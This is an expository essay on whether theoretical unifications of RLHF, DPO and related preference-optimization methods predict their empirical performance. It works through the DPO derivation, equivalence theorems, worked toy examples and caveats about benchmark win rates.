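# Do theoretical unifications of preference optimization predict which methods work in practice?

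## The shared objective and three ways of pursuing it

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a set of good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then train it on comparisons, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. They hope the model will then write more of what people prefer.

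Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate scoring model on the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model; it draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

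In theory, these methods are closely related. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that RLHF maximizes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under idealized assumptions RLHF and DPO produce the same policy (a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt). If those assumptions held in practice, the choice between the two would depend only on cost and convenience.

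Experiments nevertheless often find that some methods outperform others. Swamy and colleagues list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which reinforcement learning on fresh samples beat methods that train on a fixed dataset. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, reads the literature the same way, though he puts DPO only "a hair behind". Rafailov and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, with DPO ahead of PPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported that SimPO, one of DPO's many descendants, beat DPO by up to 7.5 points on one benchmark. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, then tuned eight such methods under one protocol and found that many of the advantages in earlier papers disappeared. Theory and experiment differ both because real training can violate the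 theorems' assumptions and because experiments can measure something the theorems do not describe.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference optimization uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The label records that the second answer was preferred, but not by how much.

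To get from such labels to a number that a computer can maximize, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data can be used to estimate differences in reward but not its absolute level.

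This is a strong assumption. It puts every response to a prompt on one scale, which rules out a population that on balance prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes all raters share that scale, but Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Swamy and colleagues concede that the model is unreasonable for labels pooled across raters but still use it for most of their analysis, as does most theory in this area.

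### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Given a reward, the shared objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved by averaging, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. If every response the policy produces is about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference, the divergence is 5 nats. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by β, so at β = 0.1, a divergence of 5 nats subtracts 0.5 from the objective.

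The objective includes a penalty because the reward is an estimate, trained on responses that the reference policy, or a model like it, might have written. Its scores are unreliable for responses very different from these, and a policy that maximizes them will end up producing the responses that the estimate overrates. The score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

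Each β defines a different optimal policy, so two training runs can share the objective's form and still have different targets. A run that earns slightly more reward at a much higher KL divergence is not obviously better. Rafailov and colleagues therefore compared methods by the whole frontier of reward against KL divergence. They trained GPT-2-large, a small model, to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they could measure both terms exactly. Over 22 runs with different settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself. Since both methods maximize the same objective, the gap reflects how well each one optimizes it. DPO's inventors ran this test, on a small model and an artificial task, but it is a clear example of two methods with the same optimum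 producing different results.

### What each method takes in, does and returns

RLHF with PPO produces a new policy from a reference policy, a set of preference pairs and a supply of prompts. It first trains a reward model by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the preference labels. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. The policy then generates responses to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts from each score β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. PPO raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, clipping each update so that the policy changes gradually. A learned value function estimates the expected result, which reduces noise in the updates. The loop repeats with new responses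 from the updated policy, and the training is called online because its data come from the policy as it learns.

DPO takes in the reference policy and a fixed set of preference pairs, and needs nothing else. It treats the quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the reward of a response, an implicit reward that the policy itself carries, and it minimizes one classification loss over the pairs. With $\hat r_w$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response and $\hat r_l$ for that of the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

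$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big).$$

A short derivation leads from the RLHF objective to this formula. Training widens the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently misranks. Training is offline because the policy generates no responses during it. DPO also produces a new policy. Its variants change the loss but keep the rest of the procedure, and together they form the family of direct alignment methods.

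Best-of-n uses a policy and a reward model without changing either. For each prompt, it draws n responses, scores them all and returns the best. It has no β, but a larger n has a similar effect to a smaller β, pushing the output further toward high reward and further from what the model would ordinarily write. Each answer requires n generations, so the extra computation happens at inference.

Rafailov and colleagues relied on the theoretical link between these methods when they tested DPO on dialogue. They wanted to compare it with PPO, but the public PPO model they tried never beat the untrained base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO instead, because the two optimize the same reward function and because of their own summarization results. DPO matched or beat best-of-128. How much we can conclude about PPO from this depends on whether methods that are related in theory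 also perform similarly, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison still matters to developers. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among recent models trained with DPO or a mixture that includes it, and says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### How experimenters keep score

Most of the rankings are based on win rates, which measure how often a judge, now usually another language model, prefers a model's response to a fixed opponent's. Fewer are based on problems with known answers.

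| Measure | Prompts | Opponent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| ArenaHard | 500 difficult, mostly technical requests | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| TL;DR summarization | Reddit posts | a human-written summary | GPT-4 or GPT-4o |
| GSM8K, MATH | school and competition mathematics | none | match with the known answer |

AlpacaEval 2 has a well-known weakness for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how bad it was by asking one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be detailed. Its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three ingredients:

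$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta \ell / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the opponent, $\Delta \ell$ the difference in length, $s$ its standard deviation and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. With this score, the same GPT-4 model moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

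Length control does not fully remove the effect of length on win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. This difference is about as large as SimPO's largest reported lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which was 6.4 points.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArenaHard, a benchmark made by filtering 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for difficulty and specificity. The judge compares each pair of answers on a five-point scale, once in each order, and resampling the 1,000 verdicts gives a confidence interval. The standard score does not correct for length. When Li and colleagues told a Llama model to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but once they controlled for length and formatting,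 the detailed version scored slightly lower than the plain one. They also found that the GPT-4 judge ranked GPT models a little higher than people did, though this should matter less when both models being compared were trained from the same base model.

Li and colleagues could separate 87.4% of the pairs among twenty well-known models with confidence. Those models differ from one another far more than two copies of one model trained with slightly different losses do. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 19.0% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO on ArenaHard, each with an interval of almost two points either way.

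TL;DR summarization is an older and easier task. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. They also compared the judge, GPT-4, with human raters. When DPO's and PPO's summaries were compared directly, the human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not, so the prompt's wording changed which method won.

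Exact-answer accuracy on GSM8K and MATH avoids these problems because an answer is right or wrong regardless of its length or style. However, it doesn't measure tone or helpfulness. Both sets are now too easy for frontier models, but they remain useful for the small models used in most of these experiments.

None of these scores measures the shared objective. A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo includes no KL penalty, and the judge's preferences may not match the reward that training maximized. A policy can therefore do better on the objective and worse on the benchmark without contradicting any theorem about the objective.

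### When a unification predicts something

An equality theorem by Swamy and colleagues predicts that RLHF and DPO will tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, both optimizations run to completion, and the best policy is realizable, meaning that the model class can represent it exactly. The equality holds for any number of preference pairs. If either method clearly wins, then one of the assumptions failed or the benchmark measures something other than the objective.

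A tie is harder to interpret. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 summaries per method, chance alone produces differences of that size. But the task may have been too easy to reveal differences between the methods, in which case they would have tied whether or not any theorem applied.

Some theorems describe a performance gap between methods, and these predict a ranking. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Shi and colleagues that splits the difference in performance between RLHF and DPO into error from what the models can represent and error from finite data. The analysis predicts which method will perform better only if we know which error dominates. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that a separate reward model can help when data are scarce or the assumptions are wrong, and that DPO is most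 attractive when the policy can capture the preferences well.

Many unifications don't predict whether two methods will perform equally well or which will perform better. Meng and colleagues note that SimPO is a special case of a general framework for offline methods, and DPO is another, but we can't infer from this which is better. A framework becomes predictive when someone adds assumptions, such as that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that a particular setting gives two of the framework's methods the same optimum.

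An explanation fitted after the result deserves less credit than a forecast, because anyone who already knows the result can usually find some assumption whose failure would account for it. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide an example of each. They observed that two methods, ORPO and ASFT, add an imitation term to a loss that already contains one, and they hypothesized that removing the extra term and fine-tuning separately beforehand would help. These changes raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. They also found that losses which compare the two responses in a pair beat losses which score each response separately, clearly on the 8-billion-parameter model but not clearly on a smaller one. They explain that the difference shows only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, but they decided which tasks were intermediate after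 seeing where the difference appeared.

Even the first case calls for some caution, because researchers write papers after running their experiments, and a hypothesis that appears before a result in the paper may have been formed after it. A theory published before someone else ran the test is much better evidence. Swamy and colleagues say openly that they worked in the other direction. They knew that online training tended to do better, and they ran new experiments to test several possible explanations. They describe the one they kept as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Such an explanation gets no credit for predicting the result it was designed to explain, and can get credit only from experiments that could have refuted it.

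## How DPO is derived from RLHF and what the equality requires

The prediction that RLHF and DPO will perform equally well rests on a short derivation. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that both methods share, find the policy that maximizes it, and rewrite the reward in terms of that policy. The algebra is exact, but it relies on several assumptions about the data, the models and the training.

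### From the shared objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and some reward function $r$. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into something to minimize, the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-\frac{r}{\beta}$. The next step absorbs the reward into the reference policy. Define

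$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore reached only at $\pi=\pi^*$.

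To find the optimum, then, multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

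The products in the fourth column add up to $Z=2.79$, and dividing each one by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the objective. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.70. A policy that always answers C gets the highest possible reward but scores only 0.39, because its KL penalty is 1.61.

So far this is ordinary RLHF theory, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. Their own step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

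$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the table it equals the true reward minus 1.03, which is $\log Z$. For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

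$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given response. DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels. The resulting DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$ over all pairs, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

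DPO uses the same loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, but with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Once the fit is complete, the policy is already optimal for the fitted reward, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

The three-response example shows that this works. Suppose the data reveal the exact probability $p$ with which people prefer one response to another. If $u$ is the gap in implicit reward, the expected loss on that pair is

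$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(u)-p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(u)=p$, which makes the implicit reward gap equal to the true gap. The reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, so people prefer B to A, and C to B, 73% of the time. DPO therefore makes B $(0.3/0.5)\times e\approx1.63$ times as probable as A, and C $(0.2/0.3)\times e\approx1.81$ times as probable as B. The only probabilities with those ratios that sum to 1 are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. DPO has reached the RLHF optimum without computing $Z$ or training a reward model.

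Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio of two policies can represent any reward function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Adding such an amount changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Among reward functions that differ only by such an amount, exactly one has the log-ratio form. The prompt-dependent amount also cancels when people rank several responses at once, under a generalization of Bradley–Terry called the Plackett–Luce model.

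Subtracting the normalizing constant from every reward doesn't change PPO's optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that without some such baseline, the updates can be very noisy. PPO uses its value function as that baseline, but the value function can be hard to train. So the derivation includes a reason why two methods with the same optimum might produce different results, as they did in the film-review experiment.

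### When both methods must return the same policy

The example relied on exact preference probabilities. Swamy and colleagues proved an equality that holds for whatever finite set of pairs the developers have. Their theorems compare two kinds of reward. A global reward comes from a model that reads the whole response and outputs one number, as in RLHF. A local reward is a sum over the tokens of the response, each contributing the log-probability that some policy gives it:

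$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_{h}\log\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})=\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The central assumption is that the reward model can represent exactly the functions that are log-probabilities of some policy in the policy class. This is plausible because the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, but it is not guaranteed.

Their simpler theorem sets β to 1 and leaves out the reference policy, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. Under these conditions, RLHF returns the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the labels by maximum likelihood. Suppose reward-model training finds a best-fitting reward $\hat r$. Because the classes match, $\hat r$ is the log-probability of some policy $\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then finds the policy closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional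 to $\exp(\hat r)$. Since $\exp(\log\hat\pi) = \hat\pi$, that policy is $\hat\pi$ itself, which maximum likelihood would have found in one stage.

In a second theorem, Swamy and colleagues restore the reference policy and conclude that RLHF equals DPO. This version also needs realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies, because the target of the reinforcement learning stage is now proportional to the product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\times\hat\pi$. A network that can represent each of two distributions can't necessarily represent their product. DPO's optimum is the same product, so the two methods agree under this assumption.

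Neither theorem requires a large dataset or one that covers all the responses. That seems to conflict with the usual view that DPO needs good data, but two different claims are involved. One is that RLHF and DPO return the same policy. The other is that this policy is the optimum for people's true reward. They need different assumptions:

| Assumption | Needed for RLHF and DPO to agree? | Needed to reach the true optimum? |
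|---|---|---|
| Both fit a Bradley–Terry likelihood to the same pairs | Yes | No, other losses can also reach it |
| The labels really follow a Bradley–Terry model | No | Yes |
| Same β and same reference policy | Yes | Yes, they define the optimum |
| Reference policy gives every response some probability | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model and policy can express the same rewards | Yes | Not if each can express the true one |
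| The best policy is realizable | Yes | Yes |
| Both optimizations run to completion | Yes | Yes |
| Enough pairs, covering all the responses | Only to make the answer unique | Yes |

Suppose the data has incomplete coverage because annotators compare A with B and never see C. The likelihood fixes the ratio of B to A at 1.63 but doesn't depend on how often the policy answers C, so two policies with that ratio have the same DPO loss even if one answers C 1% of the time and the other 99%. Similarly, a reward model trained on these labels could give C any score and fit them equally well. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same set of policies they might return, which is what Swamy and colleagues mean when they say the methods share their optima regardless of coverage. But a training run returns only one policy from that set, and no theorem guarantees that PPO and DPO will return the same one.

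The data determine the whole policy only if the comparisons for each prompt link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. Real datasets fall far short of this. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and compared all six pairs, which links the four completions to one another but not to any other text the model could write. The rest of the policy depends on how the network generalizes, and a reward model and a policy may generalize differently.

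The requirement of equal β is easy to break, and the effect can be large. In the three-response example, the optimal policy at β = 10 gives the responses probabilities of about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference policy, while at β = 0.1 it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on C. The film-review experiment used a target KL divergence to control PPO and β to control DPO, so comparing whole frontiers was fairer than comparing single runs.

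Swamy and colleagues also tried to meet their own assumptions in practice by training reward models and policies from the same checkpoint on the same data. Online training still did better than offline training. If the theorem is right, at least one of the remaining assumptions must have failed.

### Annotators who disagree

People often explain why DPO loses to RLHF by citing the assumption, listed in the table, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption is usually false when annotators disagree, but its failure doesn't favour either method.

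Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, since the cycle favours none of them. RLHF then returns the reference policy, because moving away from it can't increase the reward. DPO optimizes the same likelihood through the policy, and at its optimum the three implicit rewards are equal, which again gives the reference policy.

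Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study disagreement among users in general. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. RLHF pools the labels and fits one reward, which describes what they call a "mythical user". They show that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting and therefore performs just as badly.

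They measure how badly by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, the worst case grows at least exponentially with the Bradley–Terry temperature, a parameter that sets how decisively users choose the response they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call this parameter β, but it is not the weight on the KL penalty.)

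The example behind this result has a popular response that the reference policy almost never produces and two less popular ones that it produces often. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular response, so the pooled fit is accurate on those at the expense of the rare comparisons between the other two. Of those two, it gives the higher reward to the one with much lower average utility. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to the popular response, so optimizing the fitted reward moves it to the worse of the other two.

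Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem because it doesn't fit a reward function. It looks for a policy that at least ties with every other policy within the KL limit in head-to-head preferences. At a temperature of 5, its distortion is never more than about 2.5, and no method can guarantee less when there are many responses and each user makes only one comparison.

Annotator disagreement therefore predicts that Nash learning will do better than both RLHF and DPO in the worst case, but not which of those two will do better. A gap between them would need another cause, possibly the choice of comparison pairs. When no single reward fits the annotators' preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs they compared, so a reward model and a DPO policy trained on different pairs can have different targets even with unlimited labels. If Bradley–Terry held, the two would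 converge given enough labels. Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time and allow the policy to be any distribution, so their equivalence also doesn't establish what happens when annotators disagree and the model is too small to fit everything.

### Must the optimum favour the chosen response?

Some recent papers argue that the equality holds in fewer cases than the derivation suggests. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, state that DPO's target is not the closed-form optimum that Rafailov and colleagues gave. This can't be true in general, since in the three-response example the policy that minimizes DPO's loss is exactly that optimum. Their framework includes a close relative of DPO that draws its pairs from the policy as it trains, whereas DPO uses a fixed set. But the source of the pairs can change the target only if the pairs miss some responses or the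 policy can't fit them all.

A more specific claim comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They start from a true observation. At the RLHF optimum, the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

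If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the reward term may be too small to compensate, and the RLHF optimum then favours that response too. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum favours the chosen response in every pair.

A small example tests the claim. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The reference log-odds are −2.2, so the RLHF optimum has log-odds of −1.2, and the chosen response rises from 10% to 23%, which breaks the condition. With exact preference probabilities, 73% of the labels favour the chosen response and 27% favour the rejected one. The DPO loss is then lowest where the implicit gap is 1, which puts DPO's log-odds at −1.2 as well, so the two methods agree even though the condition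 fails. Moving further, to even odds, would raise DPO's expected loss from 0.58 to 0.70.

The disagreement with the theorem comes from how its proof counts labels. To show that the equality breaks, Yang and colleagues start at the RLHF optimum, raise the log-odds of the chosen response slightly, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. Their calculation includes only the winning label for each pair. In the example, raising the log-odds at the optimum reduces the loss from the 73% of labels that favour the chosen response, but increases the loss from the other 27% at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

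The calculation also never uses the violated condition. It would work equally for a reference policy that already favoured the chosen response, and the result would then contradict the other half of the theorem. For that half, Yang and colleagues use exact preference probabilities and conclude that the RLHF optimum minimizes the DPO loss. Later in the same appendix, they give DPO's optimum as the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, which is the RLHF optimum, and they attach no condition to it.

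So the proof relies on one-sided labels. If every pair appears with only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whatever the reference policy. But a reward model trained on those labels would also widen its gap without limit. The proof avoids this by assuming that RLHF has the true reward while DPO has only the labels, so the difference it shows comes from knowing the reward rather than estimating it.

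The remaining warning applies to the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Training can lower the DPO loss, even to its minimum, and leave a policy that still favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can do the same, and they call this outcome the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A developer who dislikes the result can lower β. At β = 0.4, both methods would give the chosen response in the example a probability of about 57%.

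The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring chosen responses. In the loss, this term becomes a margin that the implicit reward gap must exceed. CPO therefore has a different optimum by design, and its results test that objective more than they test whether DPO matches RLHF. The comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard include no RLHF run.

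On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO came out slightly ahead of the other offline methods:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% (27.2 to 30.4) |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% (27.3 to 32.3) |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% (30.7 to 35.0) |

The ArenaHard lead over DPO is just large enough that the two intervals don't overlap. The lead over SimPO is not.

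Yang and colleagues also found that their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs at β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret because the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the reward term averaged 0.2. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses usually have much lower totals. Much of the 45.5% may be pairs in which the chosen response was longer.

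In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the remainder. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. These large gaps are good evidence that DPO does much worse than CPO when it starts from a bad reference policy. The closed-form optimum is a reweighted reference policy, so this weakness is expected, and RLHF should share it.

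The sign of the log-odds doesn't seem to explain CPO's advantage, though. Yang and colleagues also ran DPO with every negative reference log-odds replaced by zero, which rules out the problem described in their theorem. This version's length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They conclude that the margin helps in some way beyond preventing negative targets, which seems right given these numbers.

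## General formulas that contain DPO and its variants

CPO is one of dozens of methods that keep most of DPO but change part of its loss. Several groups have written general formulas that become DPO or one of its variants, depending on how the free parts are filled in. Most of these formulas don't predict which method will work best. One of them, combined with an assumption about how far training moves the policy, predicts that many of the variants will perform almost equally well.

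### Five losses in one notation

For a preference pair, let ρ be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios:

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward gap is then βρ. Let $\bar\ell$ be a response's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, and $\bar p=e^{\bar\ell}$ its average probability per token. For KTO, $q$ is the log-ratio of a single response and $z_0$ is a baseline.

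| Method | Loss | What differs from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | |
| IPO | $\big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | The curve |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w-\beta\bar\ell_l-\gamma)$ | No reference policy, length normalization, a margin γ |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(q-z_0))]$ if desirable, $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-q))]$ if not | No pairs, a baseline, two weights |
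| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\tfrac{\bar p_w}{1-\bar p_w}-\log\tfrac{\bar p_l}{1-\bar p_l}\Big)$ | No reference policy, length normalization, odds, an added imitation term |

IPO (identity preference optimization) makes the smallest change. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap ρ widens, while IPO's loss rises again once ρ passes 1/(2β).

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to make the reward used in training match the likelihood that governs generation. Under DPO, the response with the higher implicit reward can be the less probable one. SimPO also averages log-probability over tokens, which can change which response counts as more likely. For example, a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1.0 has a total of −100, and a 50-token response with an average of −1.2 has a total of −60, so the longer response has the higher average despite its lower total.

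*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) starts from prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, such as a thumbs up or down. Its reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, so a response counts as a gain if its log-ratio exceeds the policy's average. KTO uses a logistic curve as its value function because prospect theory's original one made optimization numerically unstable.

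ORPO's loss adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The preference term compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. *ORPO* (2024) argues that using a ratio of probabilities instead would suppress rejected responses too strongly while the model is still adapting to the domain.

### ΨPO changes the quantity being maximized

IPO came out of a more general objective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward in the shared objective with a function Ψ of the preference probability:

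$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ equals the reward difference $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. DPO has the same optimum.

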